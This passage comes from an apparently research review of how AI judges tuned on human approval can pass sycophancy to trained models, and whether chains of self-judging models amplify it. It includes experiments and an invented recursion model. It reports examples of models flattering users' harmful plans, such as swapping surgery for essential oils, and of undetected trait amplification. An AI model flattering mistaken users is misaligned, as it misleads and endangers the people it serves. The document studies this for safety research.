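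For all 20 values, the emphasising rubric produced the more sycophantic policy. If the direction were random, 20 independent pairs would all agree about once in 500,000 experiments. The results for individual rubrics are less certain. On the agreeability scale, 38 of the 40 policies had confidence intervals that overlapped the neutral policy's. Those intervals also cover only variation from the choice of test messages, not variation from repeating the training.

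The effect was much smaller than in the worked example. The increase from 36.93 to 39.88 per cent multiplied the odds of inappropriate agreement by about 1.13, whereas the example's two gaps led to policies with odds that differed by a factor of more than 7. One possible reason is that p(1 − p) was small on many prompts. Training was also short, and the difference almost doubled between steps 500 and 1,000, so its final size is unknown.

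### Randomly chosen values

In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' runs with 20 randomly drawn values, emphasising self-expression or awareness of context made the policy more sycophantic than suppressing that value did. Emphasising realistic expectations, intellectual objectivity, responsible data handling or clinical precision made it less sycophantic.

The wording of the rubrics explains much of this. The rubric for self-expression penalises answers that do not mirror the user's framing. The rubric for responsible handling of data rewards correcting factual errors, while the rubric for suppressing that value rewards going along with the user's beliefs. In each case the policy moved in the direction the rubric rewarded, as the covariance formula predicts. The random values also show that the consistent increase in the main experiment came from how the researchers selected the values, not from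 a general effect of naming a value in a rubric.

Together, the two sets of runs are good evidence for premise 4, that changing what an AI judge rewards can change how the policy treats mistaken users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn against using the effect size as an estimate for deployed systems, because they used only one small policy and one training algorithm.

GPT-OSS-120B judged every run, so any preference for flattery from its own training was present under both rubrics and largely cancels out when the two are compared. The neutral run comes closer to testing premise 2, because the change in that policy from start to finish would reflect what the judge rewards without special instructions. But runs with only one judge cannot show how much of the judge's preference came from human approval.

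### Changing the judge's own tuning

A brief search found no experiment that trained policies under two judges that differed only in whether developers had tuned them on human preferences. The closest experiment is in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, where Kim and Choi (2026) gave judges a favourite animal and tested whether the preference reached a student model. In some runs they used a system prompt to tell the judge which animal it loved, and in others they fine-tuned it on preference data.

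The students, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B, wrote only lists of numbers or invented syllables. Each student's judge was built from the same model as the student and preferred a particular animal. The reward for each list was the log-probability the judge assigned to it. After 80 steps of GRPO, Kim and Choi compared each student with a copy trained under a judge that preferred a different animal. The two judges scored lists in mostly the same way, so any consistent difference between the students had to come from the judges' different animal preferences.

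Their analysis leads to another covariance. For a list c, let d(c) be half the difference between the two judges' standardised scores. Let k(c) measure how much more probable the list becomes as the student's preference shifts towards the first animal. To a first approximation, the difference in preference between the two students after one step is proportional to

Cov( d, k ).

In the formula from Shapira and colleagues, the reward has to favour answers that show the behaviour itself, but the lists here never mention an animal. The judge's preference can still spread to the student if the judge favours lists that become more likely when the student's own preference changes, because the same parameters produce both the lists and the preference. The simpler formula leaves out this kind of effect across prompts.

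Two of the 48 combinations of student, judge, list type and animal pair failed a check on the lists. Transfer was reliable in 17 of the other 46. With a fine-tuned judge scoring syllables, transfer was reliable for four of six animal pairs in the Llama student and one of five in the Qwen student. When the Llama student wrote numbers, transfer was reliable for none of the six pairs.

The five successful transfers were also small. The relative probability of the two animals' names differed between the paired students by a factor of about 1.04 to 1.18. In the four Llama cases, the animals the students named when asked directly hardly changed. In a separate check on two of the 46 combinations, Kim and Choi removed only the part of the reward on which the two judges differed, and the transfer disappeared.

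They also found that a judge can have a preference without passing it on. Judges fine-tuned on different data to have the same preference changed the Llama student but did not reproduce the transfer. Judges from the other model family produced no detectable transfer either. How a developer trains a preference into a judge can therefore matter as much as whether the judge has it, at least when the answers show no visible sign of it.

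Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, obtained a related result from binary labels, but they varied the judge's system prompt, not its training. A Qwen 2.5 7B student wrote number sequences, and a judge told to love a particular animal sorted them into preferred and rejected ones. Training the student on these labels with direct preference optimisation made it favour the animal more than a control model did, and training it on reversed labels made it favour the animal less. The effect was weakest for pandas.

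Magistrali and colleagues chose the labels by subtracting a neutral judge's scores from the biased judge's. Developers would not normally do this, and Kim and Choi calculate that in their own design the subtraction would remove at least 96 per cent of what the judges contribute. The labels therefore isolated the judge's bias far more than labels in ordinary training would.

Flattery should be easier to pass on than a hidden preference for elephants, because the judge can detect it in the answers and reward it directly. Kim and Choi report that when judges favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers, undesirable dispositions appeared in the students' answers. Passing on visible flattery also does not require the judge and the student to share an underlying model. Judges from other model families failed to pass on a favourite animal, but developers should not therefore expect such judges to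 prevent the transfer of flattery.

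## A simple model of judges that succeed one another

When each trained model becomes the next judge, a preference for flattery can grow or fade, depending on how much a model's own flattery carries over into its judging, how strongly each round optimises, and which model each round starts from. The simple model below shows how these factors combine. It is an original illustration with invented numbers, so its percentages are not forecasts for any real system.

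### The recursion

For users who are mistaken, let p be the probability that the policy agrees with them, and let

L = ln( p / (1 − p) )

be its log-odds of agreeing. At L = 0 it agrees half the time. In the simplest case of the reweighting result from Shapira and colleagues, training adds the optimisation strength times the agreement gap to L. The strength, earlier written η, is s here.

The new assumption concerns the next judge. Suppose that a model with log-odds L, when it judges, has an agreement gap of

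G = cL + k.

The inheritance c is how much the gap rises when the judge's own log-odds of agreeing rise by 1. The pull k covers influences on the gap that don't depend on the judge's own behavior, such as a rubric or fresh human data. No study discussed so far measures c. The correlation of 0.83 in Kim and Khashabi's experiment can't be used as a value for c, because it relates two rates of giving way and involves no rewards.

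With the previous round's model as judge, the two ways of training give

restarted: L(next) = L(0) + s(cL + k)

continual: L(next) = L + s(cL + k).

The definitions of amplification and dilution compare two runs of the whole process whose first judges differ slightly in L. The retention after n rounds is the difference between the two resulting models divided by the difference between the two first judges. The bias is diluted if retention shrinks towards zero, and amplified if it rises above 1 and keeps growing.

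Retention is (sc)ⁿ for restarted training and (1 + sc)ⁿ for continual training in which the first judge is also the starting policy. With sc = 0.5, about 3 per cent of the initial difference remains after five rounds of restarted training, whereas continual training makes it 7.6 times as large. Continual training gives a larger result partly because its policy has the bias from the start. If the first judge were a separate model and the policy began without the bias, the difference would still grow, but only to about 2.5 times its original size.

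Dilution of the first judge's bias does not mean that flattery disappears. Under restarted training with sc between 0 and 1, L settles at

( L(0) + sk ) / (1 − sc).

The first judge does not affect this value, but the starting model does, because its tendency to agree re-enters every round. With sc = 0.5 and k = 0, L ends at twice its starting value.

### Five rounds with invented numbers

The table shows the percentage of the time that the policy agrees with mistaken users. In every row, L(0) = 0.2 (55 per cent agreement), s = 2, and the starting model is the first judge. Unless the row gives another value, c = 0.25 and k = 0.

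| Training and judge | 1 round | 3 rounds | 5 rounds | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restarted, previous model judges | 57 | 59 | 60 | 60 |
| Continual, previous model judges | 57 | 66 | 82 | 100 |
| Restarted, first judge stays | 57 | 57 | 57 | 57 |
| Continual, first judge stays | 57 | 62 | 67 | 100 |
| Restarted, previous model judges, c = 0.6 | 61 | 75 | 88 | 100 |
| Restarted, previous model judges, k = −0.2 | 48 | 42 | 41 | 40 |
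| Continual, previous model judges, k = −0.2 | 48 | 23 | 2 | 0 |

All four rows with the standard values look the same after one round. A developer who measured sycophancy only after that round could not tell whether it would soon level off or keep growing.

Under continual training, keeping the first judge slows the growth of L but does not stop it. That judge's gap stays at 0.05, so L rises by 0.1 every round. When the judge changes too, each increase is larger than the one before.

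L also grows more when the judge is replaced more often. Over the five continual rounds, it becomes 3.5 times as large with a fixed judge and 7.6 times as large with a new judge each round. If the developer replaced the judge after every tiny update while keeping total optimisation the same, the factor would approach e^2.5, or about 12. *RecurSE* (2026) describes real training that comes close to this schedule, in which a model learns to apply rubrics while a copy of itself, refreshed at every step, scores its reasoning. However, its task is rubric grading, so it does not indicate what c would be for flattery.

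Restarting stops runaway growth only if sc is below 1. In the row with c = 0.6, sc is 1.2 and agreement reaches 88 per cent after five rounds, more than under continual training with the smaller c. Lee and colleagues' settings imply a strength of 19, so c would have to be below about 0.053. The effective strength of real training may be much lower.

A negative k represents a rubric that penalises agreement. Under continual training, agreement with mistaken users falls to 2 per cent, which is desirable. But a crude rubric may also penalise agreement with users who are right. Suppose the model agrees with correct users 65 per cent of the time on some hard questions, and the same c and k apply. After five rounds, that rate falls to 61 per cent under restarted training and 36 per cent under continual training. The correction overshoots because each judge is less favourable to agreement than the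 last, and the unchanged rubric adds its penalty again.

Continual training also makes the result sensitive to the size of the correction. In the example, a k of −0.05 exactly cancels the first judge's preference. With −0.04, agreement with mistaken users rises to 61 per cent after five rounds, and with −0.06 it falls to 48 per cent.

### Published theory for a fixed judge

The rows in which the first judge stays closely resemble a process studied in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024). A model produces K candidates, and a curator picks one with a probability that depends on its reward r. The next model learns to imitate the picks. When K is very large, each round multiplies an answer's probability by exp(r), then rescales all the probabilities so that they sum to 1. After t rounds, the result is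 the same as one round of RLHF in which the penalty for moving away from the starting model has a weight of 1/t.

Many rounds at low strength with the same judge can therefore have the same effect as one round at high strength. In the example, five continual rounds at strength 2 give the same 67 per cent as a single round at strength 10. With few candidates, the change is slower because no answer's probability can grow by more than a factor of K in one round.

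Ferbach and colleagues also proved that without outside data, the model ends up producing only the highest-scoring answers it could produce at the start. Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, found that this end point is unstable because small changes in the reward can lead to a very different model. In the simple model, a fixed agreement gap of 0.01 eventually takes the policy to 100 per cent agreement, and a gap of −0.01 takes it to zero.

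Mixing in enough data from a fixed reference source each round removes this instability. Zhao and colleagues prove that the process converges to a single end point, whatever model it starts from, when the reference share exceeds 1 − 1/K, where K is the number of candidates the curator chooses between. This threshold is half of the data for two candidates and three quarters for four. The reference data also ensure that the model sometimes disagrees with users. If they make up 60 per cent of the training data and correct mistaken users 45 per cent of the time, an ideal learner must correct them at least 27 per cent of the time, however strongly the judge's scores favour flattery.

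*When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) extends the convergence result to two models that learn from each other's curated output, again provided that real data make up a large enough share. All these proofs assume a fixed rule for assigning rewards, so they do not cover a judge whose preferences change with the policy, the case that could turn steady growth into accelerating growth.

### Guarantees for self-rewarding training

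The judge does change in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which proves that the influence of a poor initial model decays exponentially over the rounds. This decay resembles dilution, whereas the simple model predicts amplification under the continual training that the paper studies. The two results are compatible because the proof concerns the model's confidence, while the simple model concerns the direction in which it leans.

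Their measure of the initial model is a condition number,

κ = E[ 1 / π(y*) ],

where y* is the model's own most likely answer to a prompt. A model that spreads its probability over many answers has a high κ. Now take two models that can give only two answers to a mistaken user. One agrees 55 per cent of the time, and the other corrects 55 per cent of the time. Both have a κ of about 1.8, so the measure does not distinguish the flatterer from the honest model.

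Fu and colleagues define the reward for an answer as its log-probability under the current model. With two answers, the agreement gap is then

ln p − ln(1 − p) = L.

This makes c = 1 and k = 0 by definition, so it tells us nothing about c in an actual judge. Each round multiplies L by 1 + s. If s is 0.5, the first model reaches 82 per cent agreement after five rounds, and the second falls from 45 to 18 per cent. Both become more confident and κ drops to about 1.2 in each case, as the theory leads one to expect. (The two-answer case follows from the published definitions, but the paper does not discuss it.)

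The researchers acknowledge that the early rounds are "not aimed at fitting an external true preference", but they still present the result as a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases. It does protect against excessive uncertainty, but not against a consistent lean towards agreement. *Bias Amplification* (Wang, 2025) draws a similar distinction from experiments with GPT-2, in which political bias kept growing even when the collapse of text quality was mitigated.

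The outcome depends mainly on the choice of reward. A judge that scores answers against a rubric, as in Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding models, does not necessarily prefer the answer it was most likely to write. Its c could be well below 1, and the rubric could contribute a k in either direction. The proof also assumes that each prompt has a single most likely answer, ahead of the next by some minimum margin in every round. If a model were exactly undecided between flattery and correction, it would have no initial preference for training to amplify.

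### Iterated learning

An older theory, iterated learning, supports the prediction for restarted training. In this theory, each learner studies examples produced by the previous learner, forms a belief about the rule behind them, and produces examples for the next. Researchers first used it to model how languages change as each generation learns from the last. Every learner starts with the same prior, which is the probability it gives each rule before seeing any examples.

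*Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) summarises the classic result that if learners update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the chain converges to their prior, whatever examples it began with. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (2016) describes this process as a loss, since learners are eventually taught only what they already know. The first teacher corresponds to the first judge, whose influence fades, and the shared prior corresponds to L(0), which every restarted round brings back.

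*Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reaches a stronger conclusion because it changes one assumption. Its learners pick the most probable rule instead of choosing rules at random in proportion to their probability. The chain then settles on one rule that the prior favours, even if only slightly. In the case of flattery, a shared prior that gives 55 per cent to "agree with the user" would leave the chain at 55 per cent agreement in the classic version and could take it to 100 per cent in this one. Restarted training in the simple model falls between the two, at 60 per cent.

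Filtering can change which rule the chain settles on. Ren and colleagues add a phase in which feedback excludes some of the possible rules, and prove that the chain then settles on a rule that the prior favours among those that remain. A judge would act as such a filter if it reliably rejected false agreement. Scoring false agreement slightly lower would not be enough, because the proof requires the feedback to exclude the unwanted rule altogether.

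The researchers acknowledge that their theory fits self-rewarding training only loosely, since models trained this way pass on evaluations as well as examples. They tested a related form of preference training, in which Llama 2 7B learned over many rounds from an AI annotator's rankings and its answers grew longer. Telling the annotator to prefer concise answers acted like a negative k, restraining the growth in length while keeping the answers helpful. Too strong an instruction overcorrected and made the answers less helpful.

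### Data feedback loops

Taori and Hashimoto express the limit set by fresh human labels as a formula. Let ρ be the share of new examples that a model labels in each round, and let δ be the most by which training can shift a model's bias away from that of its data. Their bound on the total increase in bias is

δ / (1 − ρ).

The denominator has the same form as in restarted training, with ρ in place of sc. In both cases a fixed amount enters each round and only a fraction of the accumulated total carries over. But ρ is a share of the data, so it stays below 1 as long as people supply some labels, whereas sc can reach or exceed 1. Human labels can therefore guarantee a limit on the total, which restarting alone does not.

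The limit may still be too loose to help. It is 5δ if models label 80 per cent of new examples. In one of Taori and Hashimoto's experiments, 70 per cent of the labelled people in a set of image categories were female, but the first model labelled 90 per cent female. δ is therefore roughly 20 percentage points and the limit is 100 points, which rules out nothing. After 16 rounds the model labelled 97 per cent female, although the researchers had retrained it from scratch each time.

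The proof assumes that the mix of inputs stays the same and that training closely copies the bias of its data, which reinforcement learning is not designed to do.

### What the simple model leaves out

In the simple model, L can rise for ever. In practice, learning from comparisons needs answers that differ. Suppose that a policy agrees with mistaken users 82 per cent of the time and writes eight answers to each prompt, as in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' training runs. All eight will agree with the user on about 20 per cent of prompts, rising to about 66 per cent of prompts if the policy agrees 95 per cent of the time. When all eight agree, the judge cannot reward agreement over correction, though it may still favour the most effusive answer. The proof by Ferbach and colleagues includes this effect, since the gain it guarantees in each round is proportional to the variance of the (exponentiated)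 reward and is zero when every candidate scores the same.

A single L also doesn't show differences between prompts. Suppose the policy starts at L = 0.2 on medical questions and L = −0.2 on legal ones. With sc = 0.5, after five rounds of continual training, agreement is 82 per cent on medical questions and 18 per cent on legal ones, while the average stays at 50 per cent. Taori and Hashimoto observed this kind of divergence in their image experiment, where mostly female categories became more female and mostly male ones more male. If flattered users return more often or state their opinions more confidently, the mix of prompts in later rounds will also shift toward those that invite agreement.

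The recursion also follows a simpler path than some real processes. When sc is positive, restarted training moves L steadily towards its end point. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) repeatedly trained the same two base models on text from the previous generation. They found that sentence structure matched meaning more systematically for three generations, then less so. They measured a property of language rather than flattery, but their result suggests that a trend seen in the first few rounds may not continue.

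The formula for the next judge is the least certain part. A model that learns to flatter users may still penalise flattery when it grades, in which case c is zero or even negative. The value of c is also unlikely to be fixed for a given model. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) makes a similar point with a coefficient λ, which measures how far an evaluation grader shares the bias of the judge used in development. Graders from different model families can share a bias, and the same model can share less of it under another prompt.

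A changing judge also makes growth hard to see, because scores from different rounds are not on the same scale. If each judge tolerates flattery more than the last, scores can rise while the answers get worse. Estimating c would therefore require measuring both each model's agreement with mistaken users and its agreement gap as a judge, using the same prompts and answers in every round.

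## What happens in experiments that repeat the training?

Repeating the training does not by itself make a trait stronger. The broadest evidence comes from Roe and colleagues, who found that a trait's growth depended on the type of training, the amount of data and the model each round started from. In an experiment at Google DeepMind, the judge changed along with the policy, but the researchers measured sycophancy only before and after training.

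### Seven traits and a chain of models

Roe and colleagues gave models one of seven traits. "Bliss" is a mystical, effusive tone, and "lucky" is superstitious optimism. The others were hopelessness, cynicism about human nature (misanthropy), pessimism about shares in the chipmaker NVIDIA, harmful advice (misalignment) and sycophancy. In one sycophantic example, a user decides to replace all his books with rocks, and the model calls this a genius move.

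To start each chain, the researchers fine-tuned an ordinary model on a small set of model-written examples of the trait. In the supervised experiments, this seed model then answered open-ended questions about work, health and personal decisions. Its answers became the training data for the next model, whose answers trained the one after it, and so on. Each new model normally started from the original ordinary model, so the trait could pass from one cycle to the next only through the text.

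After every cycle, GPT-4o-mini scored the model's answers to 12 test questions for the trait, on a scale from 1 to 100. Because the evaluator never changed, scores from different cycles are comparable. If s(M) is a model's average score, the change by cycle j is

Δⱼ = s(Mⱼ) − s(M_seed).

A run counted as amplification if this change reached 15 points in the fourth cycle or later. The researchers chose 15 points to stay above the noise between runs.

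This threshold misses some growth. A trait that rises by 10 points and stays there doesn't count, and a seed model that scores above 85 can never qualify, because the scale ends at 100. A run can also qualify through noise, because only its highest late score has to meet the threshold. To cover a range of starting levels, the researchers searched for the smallest amounts of seed data that took the first model past 5, 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent.

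### Imitating the previous model

Under supervised fine-tuning, small changes in the amount of data determined whether a trait grew. With 24 seed examples and 30 or 40 new answers per cycle, the lucky trait grew stronger, but with 26 seed examples it almost vanished by the sixth cycle. Larger datasets gave steadier results. When each model learned from 250 or 1,000 of its predecessor's answers, the bliss score stayed roughly level, and in other runs the trait lasted for at least 20 cycles without growing.

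In most of the test questions for sycophancy, the user describes a plainly bad plan, such as giving up prescribed medication or drinking only beer, so a high score reflects unwarranted agreement rather than friendliness. The original models, Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.3 70B, scored about 23 and 20. With certain combinations of seed examples and generated answers, the score rose well above its starting point, and in the Llama model it was still high in the sixth cycle.

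Roe and colleagues then reran several cases of amplification with new random seeds, which change the sampling and training but not the settings. They kept the original seed model in half of the reruns and trained a new one in the other half. The table gives the number of reruns in which the trait amplified again.

| Trait | Same seed model | New seed model |
|---|---|---|
| Bliss | 2 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
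| NVIDIA pessimism | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Lucky | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Sycophancy | 5 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Hopelessness, restarted | 20 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Hopelessness, continual | 16 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

For sycophancy, one configuration amplified again in 5 of its 10 reruns with the same seed model, and the other configurations never did. The researchers reran only configurations that had already amplified once, so the rate for a typical configuration is probably lower.

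The zero in the last column is weaker evidence than it looks. The seed model's sycophancy rose abruptly as the seed data grew, passing the 20 per cent threshold at 14 examples and 80 per cent at 18. Because this range is so narrow, a new seed model often failed to acquire the trait, which left nothing to amplify. The reruns that kept the seed model are closer to the situation of a developer whose model already flatters users.

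The two rows for hopelessness compare restarted training, where each model starts from the original, with continual training, where each model starts from its predecessor. The trait grew about as often with restarted training (20 of 30) as with continual training (16 of 30), so carrying the previous model forward did not make growth more likely under imitation, at least for this trait.

In another set of experiments, the models wrote documents instead of answers. Each model continued a neutral opening, such as a headline about a teenager who wins a science competition, and the next model trained on the results. The researchers tested only bliss, misalignment and NVIDIA pessimism, because the other traits are hard to define in a document, which has no user to agree with. In 270 trials they found 12 cases of amplification, five each for bliss and NVIDIA pessimism and two for misalignment. Some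 of these cases persisted when the researchers changed the batch size or learning rate, so they were less fragile than the growth in chat answers. A test in which one model kept training on its own documents without restarting produced no clear growth.

### Preference training that continues or restarts

Direct preference optimisation, the method Yuan and colleagues used for self-rewarding models, gave a different result. For each question, Roe and colleagues used the latest model's answer as the preferred one and the original model's answer as the rejected one. They trained Qwen3 4B on these pairs, starting each cycle from the latest model. The lucky and bliss traits grew strongly across most settings and reached an extreme in some runs. Misanthropy grew moderately, and misalignment barely rose.

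In the early cycles, the models often scored almost the same as the original, and their trait scores rose later. Preference training can therefore widen a difference between two models that is still too small to show in the trait score. A developer who checked only the first update might see nothing unusual.

Starting each cycle from the original model mostly stopped the growth. Lucky and misanthropy scores did not rise significantly above the original model's, except for the lucky score in a run with a constant learning rate and 600 pairs per cycle, which stopped rising after the second cycle.

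The training loss helps to explain the difference between the two designs. Suppose every answer either shows the trait or doesn't, and let T be the log-odds that it does. With unlimited pairs and training that reaches its optimum, the loss gives

new T = starting T + (1/β)(latest T − original T),

where a larger β means a stronger penalty for moving away from the model that the cycle started from. (The formula follows from the published loss and sampling procedure, but the paper does not derive it.) In continual training the starting model is the latest one, so the new model keeps all of its predecessor's excess and adds to it. In restarted training the starting model is the original one, so the new excess is only the old excess multiplied by 1/β.

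Restarting therefore does not rule out growth. The researchers used values of β between 0.025 and 0.4, which at the optimum would multiply the excess by 2.5 to 40 in every restarted cycle. Nothing like that happened, so their training must have stopped far short of the optimum. That is plausible, because in the standard runs each cycle after the first used only 40 to 160 pairs, with a single pass through them. With more training, the excess could grow across restarted cycles, as the simple model predicts when optimisation is strong enough.

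In another variant of continual training, the rejected answers came from the model two cycles back instead of the original model. The lucky trait still grew reliably. So the trait grows as long as the latest model shows slightly more of it than the model it is compared with, even when that model is only two cycles older.

### Loss of coherence

Growth usually damaged the writing. In the lucky chain under supervised fine-tuning, the final model reached roughly the maximum score with answers that were mostly repeated emojis. Models with amplified hopelessness repeated apologies or the same few words.

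Amplified sycophancy would be harder to notice. Models in the amplified runs stayed fluent, though they repeatedly praised users with the formula "You're not just X, you're Y". When users planned to max out credit cards or replace surgery with essential oils, the models called the plans brave or inspiring and never advised against them. A check for broken text would probably pass such answers, and a user who likes praise might rate them highly.

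Continual preference training also did less damage than imitation. GPT-4o-mini's coherence scores stayed fairly high in most runs while the trait grew, although sentences became much shorter by the fourth cycle. The branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next words at each point in an answer, rose at first, so the models were not simply repeating one stock response. It fell sharply only in the three runs where coherence collapsed.

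### What the preference experiments leave out

Sycophancy was not among the four traits in the preference experiments, so Roe and colleagues are making a prediction when they call it "a natural candidate" for growth. The prediction is plausible because bliss grew strongly, but misalignment barely grew, so sycophancy might not grow much either.

The experiments also don't test the least certain step in the argument about judges, which is whether a model that has become more sycophantic would favour the newer behaviour. The newer model's answer won every comparison automatically. An AI judge would usually compare two answers from the same model, which might be equally flattering, and even if one were more flattering, the judge might not prefer it. The experiments therefore show only what happens if every round favours the newer behaviour.

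The experiments were also small. They used single questions rather than longer conversations, at most a few hundred pairs per cycle, and two model families. The researchers warn that large training pipelines may behave differently.

Even so, the chains that Roe and colleagues built show that a model can learn from its predecessor's text many times over without becoming more extreme, so growth in bias should not be assumed. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that biases "compound across generations" because people adopt the biases of the models they work with and their decisions return as training data. The chains did not test this route because they involved no people.

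*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) makes a similar claim about AI feedback, with sycophancy as an example. Its equation for the reward adds a consistent bias to the true quality of an answer, so it describes a single judge. The bias would grow from one judge to the next only if the trained model that takes over the judging had a larger bias than the judge before it, and the equation doesn't include such an increase.

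### Models that grade their own revisions

Early evidence on repeated self-judgement came from *Pride and Prejudice*, in which six language models criticised and revised their own work without further training. The paper defined self-bias as the average difference between the score a model gave its own output and a reference score from human annotation or an automatic metric. For translations, both scores ranged from −25 to 0, with 0 for a perfect text.

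A human annotator checked translations from Yoruba before any revision and after ten rounds. GPT-4's self-bias rose from 8.1 to 14.6 points, Gemini's from 9.6 to 17.6 and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 19.6 to 21.9, but the translations had not measurably improved. Self-bias rose partly because the procedure accepted a revision only if the model scored it higher than the previous version. The model's scores for its accepted translations could therefore only go up, whether or not the translations got better.

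Self-bias levelled off after the fifth round in the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 but kept growing in the two smaller versions.

The same researchers also tested the selection step of self-rewarding training. A model wrote up to 32 translations of a sentence, scored them all and kept the best. For Llama 2 7B, self-bias was 8.8 points with a single candidate and 20.9 with 32. Some of that increase would occur even with an unbiased judge, because the highest of many noisy scores is usually an overestimate. The result cannot show that a bias grows from one trained judge to the next, because the researchers did not train a model on the selected translations. The experiment also did not test flattery, because the translation task had no user to flatter. Later work, including that of Roe and colleagues, has nonetheless cited the paper as evidence about training.

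### When the trained model becomes the judge

A method's name is a poor guide to whether its judge changes during training. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) counts a process as self-improvement even if it relies on outside reward models or evaluators, as long as the loop runs without people. In *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026), a baseline adapted from Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding method uses a frozen copy of the starting model as its judge, so the judge stays the same while the policy changes.

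Repeated RLHF can also use the same judge in every round. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) ran five rounds, each starting from the same initial model and using the same outside model to rank the answers. A bias grew quickly in the early rounds and more slowly once both candidate answers usually carried it. The gains in quality also became smaller.

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) describe an experiment at Google DeepMind in which the judge changed at every training step. They wanted to improve a model's moral judgement by rewarding good arguments. The model, a small version of Google's Gemma 4, wrote eight answers to a dilemma from a classic novel, arguing from an ethical theory it was given. It then compared every pair of answers twice, once in each order, and picked the better argued one. If its choice changed with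 the order, the pair counted as a tie. These preferences became the reward, and the updated model both wrote and judged the answers at the next step.

The researchers tested the model on 1,391 posts from ELEPHANT, the benchmark for social sycophancy. The rate of moral sycophancy, meaning how often a model sides with the narrator whichever party to a conflict is telling the story, was 45.3 per cent before training and 44.0 per cent afterwards. The share of indirect replies fell from 25.5 to 6.2 per cent, but the share that accepted the user's framing of the problem rose from 5.2 to 7.5 per cent. Acceptance of the user's framing also rose, by 4.3 percentage points, when the replies were scored by a larger Gemma model that took no part in the training.

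Two variants of the experiment ended 3.7 and 4.6 points higher in moral sycophancy than the main run, slightly above the untrained model. One used synthetic dilemmas, and the other applied the training to the model's private reasoning as well as its answers. Each version was run only once, so differences of this size may be due to chance in training.

The judge also became less decisive. On a separate set of arguments that people had rated, it left 47.3 per cent of all pairs undecided after training, up from 33.5 per cent, mostly because its verdict depended on the order of the arguments. On pairs that both versions could decide, it agreed with the human preference about as often after training as before (82.2 against 82.4 per cent). If the same happened on the model's own answers, more pairs would end in ties and rewards would differ less between good and bad answers. Successive judges could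 then weaken the reward over time instead of strengthening a preference.

This is only a weak test of whether flattery returns. The judge saw dilemmas from novels, with no user whose opinion an answer could endorse, so it had little chance to reward agreement. A penalty also kept the policy close to the original model throughout, unlike in continual training that uses each new model as its reference point. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues acknowledge that without a run under a fixed judge, they cannot separate the effects of self-judgement from those of rewarding arguments in general. The flat result for sycophancy could mean that changing judges do not amplify it, or that this judge never had a chance to reward it.

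A chain of judges might also amplify a bias towards longer answers. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports on self-rewarding training in which the current model scores the answers. Over successive rounds, the model's length-controlled score, which discounts the advantage of longer answers, fell from 26.74 to 24.01 per cent. The paper suggests that longer answers had created a false impression of progress. This fits the growth in length that Ren and colleagues saw under an AI annotator. But without a comparison run using a fixed judge, it isn't clear that the succession of judges was responsible.

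### Which designs let a trait grow

The outcome seems to depend mostly on whether each round trains the new model to match its predecessor or to go beyond it. When training rewards a close match, imperfect copying tends to weaken a trait and only occasionally strengthens it, and with enough data the trait persists. When training continued from the previous model, this remained true in the document experiment and in most other runs.

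Preference training teaches a model to move away from one answer and towards another. If each round starts from the latest model and the comparisons keep favouring the same trait, the trait grows. It mostly stays level when each round restarts from the original model and trains it only lightly. Growth also slows when both candidate answers show the trait equally.

It is uncertain whether real judges would keep favouring the same trait. Roe and colleagues guaranteed this by always preferring the newer answer. A judge that had learned to flatter might also favour the same trait each round, or it might become less consistent, as the Gemma model did, or continue to penalise flattery in other models' answers. None of these experiments measured a judge's agreement gap from round to round, and none compared how sycophantic policies became under changing and fixed judges. Two designs with successive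 judges therefore remain untested for sycophancy: continual preference training, where sycophancy is most likely to grow, and restarted training, where it could return each time through the judge alone.

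## What could break the chain

A developer can try to stop user approval from returning by changing the ratings that tune the judge, the choice of judge, the reward, or the handover from one judge to the next. Researchers have tested most of these repairs on reward models rather than on prompted AI judges, and some repairs fixed one problem but created another.

### Better ratings

Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose collecting preference data from more representative raters and sampling for diverse views. They also propose sorting the comparisons by whether the user's claim was valid, what it was about and how open the user seemed to disagreement, then reweighting them before training. They did not train a model on rebalanced data, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

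The invented dataset of 100 comparisons used earlier shows what reweighting could achieve. Raters chose the agreeing answer 90 per cent of the time when the user was right and 30 per cent when the user was wrong, and a reward model that could not tell the two cases apart learned an agreement gap of +1.27. If the developer reweights the data so that half the users are wrong, agreement wins 60 per cent of the comparisons and the gap falls to

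ln(60 / 40) ≈ 0.41.

It reaches zero only when two thirds of the users are wrong. Beyond that point, the model learns to favour disagreement.

Reweighting makes no difference to a reward model that can already detect whether the user is right, because it leaves the raters' choices within each group unchanged. It therefore reduces a general habit of agreeing, but not flattery that raters actually chose. Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer even to invalid moral claims. Giving those comparisons more weight would reinforce that preference, so they would need new labels instead.

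Shapira and colleagues conjecture that rewards would be less sycophantic if one person wrote the prompt and another rated the answers. A rater who shares the user's misconception will tend to choose the answer that confirms it, and raters are most likely to share it when they wrote the prompt themselves. The conjecture is untested, but it is consistent with the smaller margin for invalid moral claims in HH-RLHF, whose raters only imagined having written the prompt.

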